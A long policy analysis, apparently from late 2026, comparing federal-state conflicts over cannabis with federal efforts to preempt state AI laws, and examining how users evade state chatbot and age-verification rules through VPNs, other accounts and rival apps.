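A hiring-software vendor could keep the same product and change only how it describes the product's role. Employers in New York City can do the same, because they decide for themselves whether the city's audit law covers their software. This may partly explain why so few have posted audits.

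### How would anyone know?

There appears to be no documented case of a developer keeping a model under 10^26 operations to avoid a state law. This is weak evidence that developers don't do it, since the first of these laws took effect only in January 2026. Zoorob could detect inflated THC results at 20 percent because Washington and Nevada had tens of thousands of test results. A similar analysis would be difficult for AI because few models come near 10^26 operations and developers rarely publish their computation figures.

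Developers also change how much computation they use for ordinary business reasons. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because improving a model after its main training run had become a better use of money. If a new model fell just below a legal threshold, an outsider could not easily tell whether the developer was avoiding regulation or making a similar business decision.

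Other industries give more reason for concern. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labor rules begin. Reaching 50 would have raised those firms' costs sharply and permanently. The frontier acts impose much less on a company that crosses their thresholds, so the same behavior should be rarer in AI, though it could become more common if states add costly duties to the same definitions.

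### The case for simple thresholds

Lawmakers set thresholds to spare small companies. A ten-person startup might give up if it had to hire lawyers to find out whether its model was dangerous enough to regulate. With a computation threshold, it can know whether the rules apply before training begins. A test of what a model can do would be harder to evade, but a developer could run it only after training, and experts might disagree about the result. The 0.3 percent hemp limit similarly gave farmers a clear way to check whether their crop qualified as hemp.

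Tightening a threshold can also cover products that no one meant to regulate. The hemp industry's main trade group points out that the new 0.4 mg cap would ban even some nonintoxicating CBD lotions. If California lowered its computation threshold enough to cover every useful distilled model, it would also cover many companies whose models pose little risk of catastrophe. Leaving some distilled models uncovered may be acceptable while only the largest models pose such risks, but it will become less acceptable as small models improve.

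For that reason it matters how quickly the definitions can change. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature, while the European Commission can change its computation threshold without a new law and can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Hemp shows the risk of relying on legislators to act quickly. Delta-8 and THCA products were on sale for years before Congress changed the 2018 definition, and by then hemp companies had customers, employees and Senate allies to defend them.

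## What did federal non-enforcement do to cannabis, and is federal AI policy similar?

Hemp sellers could rely on a federal statute until Congress rewrote it, but state-licensed cannabis sellers never could. Their industry depends on federal officials choosing not to apply a law that is still in force, and those officials have changed the terms several times. The federal government also disagrees with many states about AI, but it has no general AI statute that it could enforce or decline to enforce.

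### Memos instead of law

In August 2002, federal agents and sheriff's deputies went to the California home of Diane Monson, who grew six cannabis plants for medical use. The deputies concluded that state law allowed the plants, but after a three-hour standoff, the federal agents destroyed them. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, sued, arguing that Congress's power over interstate trade did not extend to cannabis that was never sold and never left California.

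In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could ban homegrown cannabis even where state law allowed it. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that homegrown cannabis could end up in the national market, so Congress could reasonably decide that an exception would undermine the ban. The ruling confirmed that obeying state law is no defense to a federal charge. But it did not require prosecutors to bring charges, and for the next two decades federal policy consisted mostly of instructions about when to do so.

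In the first memo, issued in October 2009, Deputy Attorney General David Ogden told federal prosecutors in medical-cannabis states not to focus on people in "clear and unambiguous compliance with existing state laws." Many people treated this as permission. Colorado's medical registry grew from several thousand patients at the start of 2009 to more than 100,000 by the end of 2010, though a state board's refusal to limit the number of patients each supplier could serve also contributed. In June 2011, Ogden's successor, James Cole, wrote that the 2009 memo had never been meant to protect large commercial growers. That October, although the federal statute had not changed since the first memo, California's four U.S. attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors for their districts, began threatening to seize property from dispensaries' landlords.

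Cole issued a more generous memo in August 2013, after Colorado and Washington had legalized adult use. The Justice Department would generally leave enforcement to states that had strong regulatory systems, as long as those systems protected eight federal priorities:

- keeping cannabis away from minors
- keeping the revenue away from gangs and cartels
- preventing diversion to states where cannabis is illegal
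- preventing licensed businesses from serving as cover for other drug trafficking
- preventing violence and the use of guns in the trade
- preventing drugged driving and other harm to public health
- keeping growers off public land
- keeping cannabis off federal property

The memo worked partly as regulation. Washington State built its tracking system with the diversion priority in mind, although Congress could not have ordered the state to build one. But the memo gave businesses no legal defense and set no measurable standard for states. At the end of 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Justice Department had not documented how it was monitoring the effects of legalization. Oregon could therefore overproduce for years without learning how much diversion would be too much.

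### What happened when the memo went away

Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the Cole memo on January 4, 2018, three days after California's adult-use stores opened, and left enforcement decisions to each U.S. attorney. The U.S. attorney in Colorado said his approach would not change. The one in Massachusetts declined to promise that licensed businesses were safe from prosecution. The one in Oregon said he would focus on overproduction and shipments to other states, which was close to the old policy.

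No wave of prosecutions against licensed companies followed, and the number of people sentenced for federal marijuana trafficking kept falling. Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, helped protect the industry by blocking Justice Department nominees until President Trump assured him in April 2018 that the department would leave Colorado's companies alone. William Barr, who succeeded Sessions, said at his confirmation hearing in January 2019 that he did not want to upset the expectations businesses had formed under the Cole memo.

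So non-enforcement continued after the document was rescinded. By 2018 the industry had employees, investors and tax revenue in several states, and a crackdown would have lost the administration support there. A smaller industry might not have been spared. The 2011 enforcement campaign in California took place when fewer states had legalized cannabis and fewer members of Congress supported licensed companies.

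### The spending rider

Medical cannabis has firmer protection because of a spending rider that Congress first passed in December 2014 to keep the Justice Department from blocking state medical programs. The department argued that it could still prosecute individuals, because prosecuting them doesn't stop a state from doing anything. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument. It held that the department could not spend money to prosecute people who had strictly complied with their state's medical law, and that defendants could have a hearing to show that they had complied.

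Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain also warned that the rider did not make medical cannabis legal, that Congress could restore the funding at any time, and that the government could then prosecute people for what they had done while the rider was in force. Prosecutors have five years to bring most such charges, so a dispensary owner in 2016 was relying on Congress to keep renewing the rider until at least 2021.

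Congress has renewed it in every budget since. The current version is in the January 23, 2026 spending law, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026). Stopgap spending laws normally carry such riders forward, so this protection probably also runs until December 11, the day the hemp ban is due to start. The annual provision has lasted longer than any of the memos, most likely because removing it would take a deliberate vote.

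The rider's protection also varies by region. In 2022 the First Circuit, which covers Maine and Massachusetts, declined to require strict compliance with state law, reasoning that almost any business breaks some rule. It still let prosecutors proceed against growers in Maine who had used the state's medical program as a front for illegal sales. A dispensary with a minor record-keeping violation may be safer from federal prosecution in Maine than in California. The rider does not protect adult-use sellers, who now account for most legal sales, in any state.

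### Sealed markets, taxes and banks

Prosecutors mostly held back, but the federal ban still had effects because other laws depend on it. Interstate shipping stayed illegal, and the Cole memo had made diversion to other states a reason to prosecute. Traders would normally buy cannabis where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive until the price difference fell to roughly the cost of transport. Suppose a pound sells wholesale for $600 in Oregon and $2,000 in a state that has issued few licenses. A truck carrying 500 pounds from Oregon to that state could earn $700,000 before expenses. Because licensed companies may not make that shipment, the glut in Oregon and the high prices in the other state persist, and smugglers collect the difference.

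The lack of legal interstate trade also protected states with strict rules. Vermont's 5 mg gummies didn't have to compete with Colorado's 10 mg gummies in Vermont stores. State product rules might have converged sooner if companies had been able to ship nationwide.

Oregon in 2019 and California in 2022 prepared for an interstate market by passing laws that would allow cannabis trade with other states if federal law changes. The laws would also take effect if the Justice Department issued a memo tolerating the trade, because legislators had seen federal cannabis policy set by memo.

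**Taxes.** Section 280E of the tax code denies ordinary business deductions to anyone trafficking in Schedule I or II drugs. Congress added it in 1982 after a convicted drug dealer successfully claimed such deductions. Sellers can subtract the cost of the goods but not rent, wages or advertising. A store with $10 million in sales, $6 million in cost of goods and $3 million in other expenses makes a $1 million profit. At the 21 percent corporate rate, an ordinary store would owe $210,000, but a cannabis store pays tax on $4 million and owes $840,000, or 84 percent of its profit. Growers pay less extra tax because they can count more of their spending as the cost of goods.

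**Banking.** Money from cannabis sales is the proceeds of a federal crime, so a bank that accepts it risks a money-laundering charge. In February 2014 the Treasury's financial-crimes office told banks how to serve cannabis businesses. Banks had to file a suspicious activity report on every such customer, even those that obeyed all state rules, and sort these customers partly by whether they seemed to violate a Cole priority. The Treasury kept this guidance after Sessions rescinded the Cole memo, so banks kept checking customers against priorities that the Justice Department had abandoned. Several hundred of the roughly nine thousand banks and credit unions have served cannabis businesses. The House has repeatedly passed bills to protect them, but none has become law.

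**Product standards.** Federal agencies also did not do some of the safety work for cannabis that they do for other crops. The Environmental Protection Agency approves pesticides for particular crops, but it did not do so for cannabis because federal law prohibited it, so each state wrote its own list of pesticides that growers could use. These separate lists are one reason testing differs between states.

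### Justice Thomas's objection

In June 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case from the owners of Standing Akimbo, a Colorado medical dispensary, who were resisting a demand for records from tax officials applying Section 280E. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the Court should not take the case but wrote separately to criticize federal policy as a "half-in, half-out regime that simultaneously tolerates and forbids local use of marijuana." He thought an ordinary person might reasonably believe that the government had given up the ban, and then discover through a tax bill or a refused bank account that it had not.

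Thomas had dissented in *Raich*, and he argued that its reasoning no longer fit the facts. The Court had let Congress prohibit homegrown cannabis because an exception would undermine a comprehensive national ban. If the government no longer treats the ban as comprehensive, the case for applying it to cannabis that stays within one state is weaker. Massachusetts cannabis businesses made this argument, and the First Circuit rejected it in 2025 because Congress had kept the ban for adult-use cannabis and the rider covers only medical programs.

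Thomas's description is accurate, but his legal theory would fix only part of the problem. If courts struck down the ban on cannabis that stays within one state, licensed sellers would be safe from prosecution, but the ban on interstate shipping and the glut in Oregon would remain.

### The April 2026 order

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche changed the law itself for part of the industry. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), an order effective April 28, moved marijuana covered by a state medical license from Schedule I to Schedule III. Rescheduling normally requires a long formal process. Blanche avoided it by invoking a provision that lets the attorney general place a drug in whatever schedule he considers best for meeting treaty obligations.

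The order relies heavily on state law and sets no federal product standard. A state medical license is conclusive proof that the holder may do business under state law, and if the state suspends the license, the federal registration is suspended automatically. DEA will accept state rules on packaging, disposal and physical security in place of its own. Apart from a federal warning label, a registered company can therefore meet federal packaging rules by following Vermont's rules in Vermont and Colorado's in Colorado.

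Blanche justified relying on state systems by finding that, as a whole, they had shown a lasting ability to prevent diversion and protect public health. The record is more mixed, since Oklahoma has a medical program and its growers supplied illegal markets across the country.

The treaty requires a government agency to buy the entire cannabis harvest, so DEA will buy each registered grower's crop at a nominal price and sell it back at the same price plus a fee.

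Two identical gummies can now have different legal status depending on the license under which a store sells them:

| How the store sells the gummy | Schedule | Legal under the Controlled Substances Act? | Does the rider block prosecution? | Ordinary tax deductions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical license and DEA registration | III | Yes | Yes, but the store should not need it | Yes |
| Medical license, no registration | III | No, unless the store applied by late June 2026 and is awaiting a decision | Usually | Yes |
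| Adult-use license | I | No | No | No |

Even the first row needs a qualification, because the order leaves state markets closed to one another. The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act still bans introducing unapproved drugs into interstate commerce, and marijuana is not an approved drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). Registration also can't exceed the scope of the state license, and state licenses generally cover sales only within the state.

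It does create a new opening for regulatory arbitrage. If half of the store's business in the tax example were medical, its tax would fall from $840,000 to about $525,000, and if all of it were medical, to $210,000. The store now has a strong reason to persuade regular customers to get medical cards. Its savings will depend on how the Treasury tells businesses to divide their expenses.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026), opponents of the order argue that Blanche decided a question of great economic and political importance without clear permission from Congress, and that treating chemically identical products differently because of a license denies equal protection. The second argument has some force as a criticism of the policy, since a license does not change the drug. A drug-testing trade association and a would-be maker of cannabis medicines asked the federal appeals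 court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the order while they sued. Cannabis Business Times' *Federal Court Denies Anti-Rescheduling Parties' Motion to Stay Schedule III Cannabis Order* reports that the court refused on September 9.

### Registered in seven states, refused in others

Nearly 7,000 businesses applied for registration in time, according to the DEA list described in *Nearly 7,000 Marijuana Businesses Have Applied For Federal Protections* (Angell 2026). On October 30 the Justice Department announced that DEA had registered more than 900 dispensaries. That is about 13 percent of the applicants. The registered dispensaries are in seven states, according to *Uncle Sam Just Signed Off on 900 Medical Marijuana Dispensaries* (Hasse 2026).

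DEA refused others because their states issue licenses that let one business serve both patients and recreational customers. Angell reported in *DEA Refuses To Approve Marijuana Businesses* (2026) that DEA, in an order to a Minnesota business, declined to register operators licensed under such a system. By November 11 it had rejected applicants in at least six states and the District of Columbia, according to Angell's *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* (2026). Dispensaries could thus be denied federal status because their state had merged its medical and adult-use licenses to save paperwork.

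The remaining applicants had until November 29 to bring their supply chains into compliance. Under the April order, registered companies may pass cannabis only to one another or to patients, so a store's status depends on its suppliers as well as its own license. Gillian Schauer of the Cannabis Regulators Association, which represents state regulators, expected this to split the trade into a DEA market and a state-only market. She warned in *DEA's Approach To Marijuana Rescheduling Is Creating Deep Uncertainty* (2026) that in many states neither market would have enough growers, manufacturers and stores to function.

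Companies sued over these restrictions. DEA told the court that its late-October guidance had "changed nothing," which the companies disputed, according to Angell's *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions* (2026). Three Republican-led states also filed a brief arguing that the restrictions would harm their programs, patients and businesses, according to Angell's *GOP-Led States Take Marijuana Businesses' Side In Legal Challenge* (2026). The April order had stated that it would have no substantial direct effect on the states.

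Around November 25, the same appeals court temporarily blocked DEA from enforcing the new restrictions, as Angell reported in *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules* (2026). The court suspended the November 29 deadline for businesses that had applied on time, but not the formal notices through which DEA had begun refusing particular applicants, according to Gilmore's *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline* (2026). It has not yet decided whether either the order or the restrictions are lawful.

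State regulators have started to adapt. California marks licenses as medical or adult-use, and the California Department of Cannabis Control's *Federal rescheduling resources* explains how businesses can request a change of designation or separate out a medical retail license. The state is doing this voluntarily, to help businesses that want the federal benefits qualify for them.

### The hearing on everything else

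The Justice Department proposed moving all marijuana to Schedule III in May 2024. A hearing on the proposal stalled in January 2025, and DEA's only administrative law judge retired that July, Gibson Dunn notes. A new hearing opened on June 29, 2026. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* page has transcripts of 11 days of proceedings and an order on the written arguments that will follow, but no decision.

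Rescheduling marijuana to Schedule III would end the Section 280E penalty for adult-use stores, but recreational sales would remain a federal crime, the Congressional Research Service explains, and the mandatory minimum sentences for large quantities of marijuana would stay the same. Jacob Sullum of the libertarian magazine Reason wrote that the April order left federal prohibition "essentially untouched," and that would still be largely true for adult-use stores after rescheduling.

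### Federal policy on state AI laws

The federal government has tried by legislation, executive order and the threat of lawsuits to stop states from regulating AI, but so far it has not overridden a state AI law by statute.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding, and a last-minute compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort, voted for removal once the compromise had failed. But the vote still shows that a broad ban with no federal protections in its place had little support when senators voted on it by itself. Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time by attaching preemption to the annual defense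 bill, but gave up in December.

#### Executive Order 14365

President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose some of their money from a $42.45 billion broadband program. It required other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

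An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself. Courts would have to accept the task force's arguments, and states could object that only Congress may attach new conditions to money it has already approved. States kept legislating after the order. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and the Illinois frontier act and New York's chatbot law followed in 2026. Colorado weakened its 2024 act, but businesses had been pressuring the state long before the order. Federal threats may still have kept legislators from introducing some bills, but that effect is much harder to measure.

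The order asked for a legislative proposal that would leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety. This exemption may steer legislators toward chatbot laws for minors and away from rules on model development. Many states have passed companion-chatbot laws, but news of teenagers harmed by chatbots was enough reason to pass them even without the order.

#### The June 2026 order

In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October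 analysis in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Federal AI policy is looser on paper than in practice, the reverse of federal cannabis policy. Review is voluntary, but an AI developer can guess that refusing would be unwise, whereas a cannabis grower could guess that a strict statute would not be enforced. Both have to predict what officials will do because the text doesn't settle it.

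The June order does not displace any state law. The three frontier acts let officials accept a federal standard in place of their own, but the order is unlikely to qualify. Its review is voluntary and the criteria are unpublished, so a state would struggle to judge whether the review was as strict as its own law.

### Bills to preempt state AI laws

The most detailed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy models.

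According to a document from Trahan's office, California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of its watermarking law. The document also lists the frontier acts of California, New York and Illinois as laws that would be "federalized," though the draft itself does not distinguish this from preemption. Illinois's governor had not yet signed his state's act.

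In place of these laws, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like those the states require, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

The line between development and use would cause disputes. New York's chatbot law looks safe from preemption because it governs what a product may do with a minor. Colorado's decision law mostly governs those who use the software, but it also requires developers to describe their training data, much like the California law that Trahan's office expects the draft to override. A company could also argue that a rule on chatbot behavior regulates development if the only way to comply is to retrain the model. Safety groups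 told Roll Call that the preemption would reach further in practice than its sponsors intended.

Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so the state acts would probably become enforceable again when the three-year limit expired, unless Congress extended the provision or the states had repealed them. Developers would then face the same three statutes, with any changes the states had made in the meantime.

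On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Anthropic would be subject to the law it was drafting, so its choices about which state rules to override deserve particular scrutiny.

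#### Prospects from January 2027

Any bill that the current Congress does not pass by early January will expire. A new bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party is likely to pass preemption alone. The Obernolte-Trahan approach has a better chance than the 2025 ban because it offers federal safety duties in exchange and lasts three years instead of ten. But its opponents include safety groups that reject any preemption and companies that may dislike its penalties of $1 million a day.

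The Colorado, Illinois and New York laws that take effect on January 1 will give companies more reason to seek relief, but preemption will save them less once they have published frameworks and set up reporting.

The House repeatedly passed bills to protect banks that serve cannabis businesses, but none became law, which suggests that broad agreement on a problem may not be enough for Congress to act. Senator McConnell, however, changed the hemp definition through a spending law that Congress had to pass to reopen the government. Congress could preempt state AI laws the same way, with little debate over where the boundaries of preemption lie. A narrow and temporary law on frontier models seems more likely than a general ban on state AI rules, and Congress may well pass neither in 2027.

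### What carries over from cannabis

The two conflicts run in opposite directions, which gives each side different powers:

| | Cannabis | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | A national ban, with an exception since April 2026 for registered medical sellers | No general statute |
| What states did | Lifted their own bans | Added duties for companies |
| What the executive branch can do alone | Prosecute, hold back or reschedule | Sue states, withhold some grants and pressure companies |
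| What Congress can do to the state laws | Ban cannabis, but not make states restore their own bans | Override them |
| Interstate sales | Illegal | Normal business |
| Who loses if federal policy changes suddenly | Businesses that invested | Residents who lose state protection, and firms that prepared for the wrong rules |

**The risk of relying on reversible policy** also applies to AI. A developer that ignores New York's RAISE Act because it expects federal relief would be making a bet similar to that of a dispensary that opened after the Ogden memo. Executive Order 14365 gives the developer no defense in a New York court. If Congress preempts the act in 2028, New York might still try to collect fines for violations in 2027, and its ability to do so would depend on how Congress wrote the law. O'Scannlain gave a similar warning about cannabis, that prosecutors could pursue offenses committed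 while the rider was in force. Unlike dispensaries, which could not comply with the federal ban and stay in business, developers can protect themselves by complying with the act.

Federal AI policy, like federal cannabis policy, can also **treat states unevenly**. DEA's decision about licenses distinguished between states based on a detail of their laws that legislators had not chosen with DEA in mind. The Commerce Department's power to label AI laws "onerous" allows similar distinctions, and a state that depends heavily on federal broadband money has more to lose than a rich one. States with fewer resources may therefore give way first, whatever the merits of their laws. A state can also adjust its categories to fit a federal scheme without being ordered to, as California's cannabis regulator did.

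Lessons from cannabis that depend on state markets being closed to one another don't apply to AI, because nothing closes state AI markets in this way. A strict AI rule could probably spread faster than the cannabis evidence suggests, and users could probably get around it more easily. AI companies also face no equivalent of the burdens on cannabis businesses' banking and tax deductions.

Cannabis is also a poor guide to how long state AI laws will last. Legalization survived hostile attorneys general partly because Congress can't make states restore their bans, but Congress could override state AI laws with one statute. *Raich* suggests that Congress's power would extend even to an open-weight model run on a home laptop.

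Preemption could also make federal non-enforcement leave a larger gap in AI regulation than it did in cannabis regulation. When federal prosecutors stopped applying the cannabis ban, state licensing, testing and age limits remained. If Congress replaced the state frontier acts with a federal law and the administration then chose not to enforce it, developers would have no enforceable safety duties. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as the Obernolte-Trahan draft would, is the main safeguard against that, but negotiators could easily drop it.

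## How does access to AI models leak across state borders?

Even if New York's chatbot law takes effect on January 1, 2027, Congress does not override it and every large company obeys it, some New York teenagers will still use the features it bars. They can disguise their location, keep an account from another state, switch to a smaller app, find a provider that ignores New York law, or run a model on their own computer. New York has a good chance of enforcing the law against a large American company that misjudged where a user was. It has little chance of enforcing it against an overseas provider, and it has nobody to pursue when a teenager runs the model herself.

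### Location and accounts

A website can estimate a visitor's location from the IP address, the number that an internet provider assigns to a connection. The databases that match these numbers to places make mistakes, for example when a phone company routes a customer's traffic through another state. When the social media app Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi in August 2025, it also wrongly blocked some people elsewhere, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Bluesky Blocks Access in Mississippi as State Age‑Verification Law Takes Effect*. Similar mistakes are likely around New York City, where people cross between three states every day.

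A user can cause the same mistake deliberately with a VPN. New York's law still covers a teenager in Manhattan who appears to be in Newark, and the state can easily take action against the company. It is less clear whether the company has broken the law, because the statute doesn't specify how to establish a user's location. A court might have to decide whether relying on the IP address was enough. The company would have a weaker excuse if it also had the user's billing address in Queens, or a year of their conversations about a school there.

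Access also leaks through accounts. If a sixteen-year-old opens an account in New Jersey and then moves to Albany, New York's law covers her as soon as she arrives. But a company that uses the account's home state to decide which version to show will keep giving her the New Jersey one. The company could fix this by checking location at each session, so an attorney general could easily argue that it should.

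Teenagers can also lie about their age rather than disguise their location, and British evidence suggests that this is more common. *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (BMG Research, 2026), commissioned by the British government, surveyed 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 about online age checks, which Britain tightened in July 2025. About 24 percent said they had got past a check by pretending to be someone else, usually someone older, and 10 percent had used a tool that changed their apparent location. These figures are self-reported, and most of the checks the children got past were weak, such as ticking a box or entering a date of birth. If New York's checks are stricter, more teenagers could disguise their location, because New Jersey has no age check.

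### Other apps built on the same model

AI developers usually sell access to their models as well as running their own chatbots. Other firms build apps that send each message to the developer's model and show the reply under their own brand. These apps can offer features that the developer has removed from its own chatbot. Long-term memory, for example, is mostly software that stores notes about the user and gives them back to the model later, and any app maker can write it. A teenager in New York can therefore regain a feature by switching apps, without leaving the state or disguising anything.

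State laws generally cover such apps. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that new statutes in Washington and Oregon apply to anyone who makes an AI companion available to users in the state or controls access to one. Washington's law therefore covers an app maker in Texas with a user in Seattle, no matter who trained the model. The statutes might also cover the model's developer, who can cut the app off, though controlling access more naturally describes the app's operator.

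Finding all the apps is harder. Eight states sued OpenAI, a well-known company, under their consumer protection laws in October 2026 (Associated Press, 2026), but an attorney general may never hear of an app with 5,000 users. Washington's officials had similar trouble with hemp, where remote sellers took far more of their time than local shops did.

### Providers that ignore the law

New York's attorney general can ask a court to award damages, shut down a chatbot and order the destruction of data, but those remedies have little effect on a provider whose staff, servers and bank accounts are all abroad.

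Many adult websites appear to risk breaking state age-check laws. By January 2026, 25 states had laws requiring such sites to check visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court had upheld the Texas law 6–3 in June 2025, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* searched the million most popular websites for 30 common age-checking services, visiting the sites from Texas, Georgia and New York. Among sites that labeled themselves as adult, it found one of these services on 14.8 percent in Texas and 13.7 percent in Georgia, though both states required checks. The true rates are probably higher, because the software could miss a check that appears only after login. The study also found more than 500 sites checking ages in New York, which had no such requirement. Most of these sites had to check ages in other states, so those laws had spilled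 over to New Yorkers.

### What users did when adult sites checked ages

State age-verification laws for pornography sites are the closest thing to an experiment on access leakage, because they took effect at different times and sites responded differently. The largest site, Canadian-owned Pornhub, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked all users, including adults, in nearly every other state that passed such a law. Its biggest rivals did not comply. XVideos, whose owner is in the Czech Republic, changed nothing.

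Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response with Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state on a scale from 0 to 100. They needed to know what people in Louisiana, for example, would have searched for without the law. No single state is a good stand-in for Louisiana, so they used a method called synthetic control, which builds one:

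1. Take the weekly searches in Louisiana before the law, and the same series for states that passed no such law.
2. Find the weighted mix of those other states that most closely tracks Louisiana in the period before the law. The mix might be 50 percent of one state, 30 percent of another and 20 percent of a third.
3. Follow the same mix after the law takes effect. It serves as an estimate of Louisiana without the law.
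4. Subtract the mix from the real Louisiana. The difference is the estimated effect.

The main results come from a version of the method that handles many states whose laws took effect on different dates. It estimates trends that the states share and how strongly each state follows them, rather than using fixed weights. Before the laws took effect, its estimates were within 2.3 points of actual searches on average.

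Over the three months after an age-verification law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than expected, while searches for XVideos were 48.1 percent higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6 percent higher. Pornhub searches fell by an average of 33.8 points, which implies a drop from an expected level of about 66 to about 33. The pattern held across 3,200 estimates that used other reasonable choices of dates, data and method. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same three percentages.

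Searches are an imperfect measure of usage, however. Google scales each term to its own peak, so a 48 percent rise for one site and a 51 percent fall for another do not show whether the same people switched sites, or how many did. Someone may search for a VPN once and then use it for years. Google also assigns searches to states by IP address, so a Texan who turns on a VPN may disappear from the Texas figures without changing what he does online. Lang and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between searches for the two sites and outside estimates of their traffic, but this supports using searches to tell the direction of a change more than its size.

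#### Browsing records

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, had better data, from a panel of about 550,000 American adults whose browsing the measurement company Comscore recorded from 2022 through 2024. Comscore's software recorded visits even when a panelist used a VPN, and the company knew from its own records where each panelist lived. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with those in states where it had not, from sixteen weeks before each shutdown to eight weeks after.

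For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites:

- 50 hours had been on sites that never restricted access, and those hours continued.
- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites, mostly through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones.
- 10 hours ended.

The laws could directly affect only the 50 hours spent on sites that obeyed them, and they cut that time by about a fifth. Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent, close to the drop in searches, but some of the lost time moved to its rivals.

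Brown and colleagues could not see whether a panelist had a VPN on, so they inferred VPN use from the time panelists still spent on blocked sites. Some of that time could have been spent looking at the notice that the site had closed, but this should have shrunk as panelists learned about the block, and the time on blocked sites held steady. The panel also missed private browsing windows, and 87 percent of the devices were desktop computers, though most visits to adult sites come from phones.

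Other studies found effects in the same direction. A partial replication from the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, found that VPN searches stayed high for about 20 weeks, while searches for free pornography rose and showed no sign of falling. Brown and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Agarwal and others that used total website traffic from five states with laws and ten without. That study also found that visitors moved to sites that did not comply and that visits fell overall.

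None of this research covered minors, whom the laws were meant to protect. Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because the younger group used VPNs more. But viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than on computers in homes without them.

#### How much of this applies to chatbots

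Access probably leaks across state borders more for adult sites than for chatbots. Half of the viewing was already on sites that ignored the laws, while the best-known chatbots in the United States belong to American companies that states can sue. Many adult sites also let people watch without an account, whereas a chatbot that remembers its users usually requires one, so the company often has a phone number, a payment card or a long history to compare with the IP address.

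A VPN lets a teenager keep the same companion and its memory of past chats, which they would lose by switching to another chatbot. The users most attached to a companion may therefore prefer a VPN to a rival app. VPN use could be common at companies that check only IP addresses, and should be much less common at companies that also use what they know about an account.

### Companies that block a state

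Some companies respond to a state law by withdrawing a product or feature from the state, which protects them from fines but may push users toward alternatives.

In August 2025 Illinois barred the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions (Silverboard and Santana, *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, 2025). The ban applies to services offered "to the public in this State" (quoted by the Consumer Federation of America), so companies elsewhere with Illinois users must comply. Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped people in Illinois from setting up profiles, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Ash's message to them called the law misguided and complained that it left general chatbots unregulated.

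The complaint has some merit, though Ash had an obvious interest in making it. OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as therapy, but many people use it that way, and the think tank AEI calls this a blind spot in the law. Someone in Chicago who can't open an Ash account can describe the same troubles to a general chatbot without crossing a border or using a VPN. Illinois may have moved some people from a product built for therapy to one that wasn't. Nobody appears to have measured how many, or whether they were worse off.

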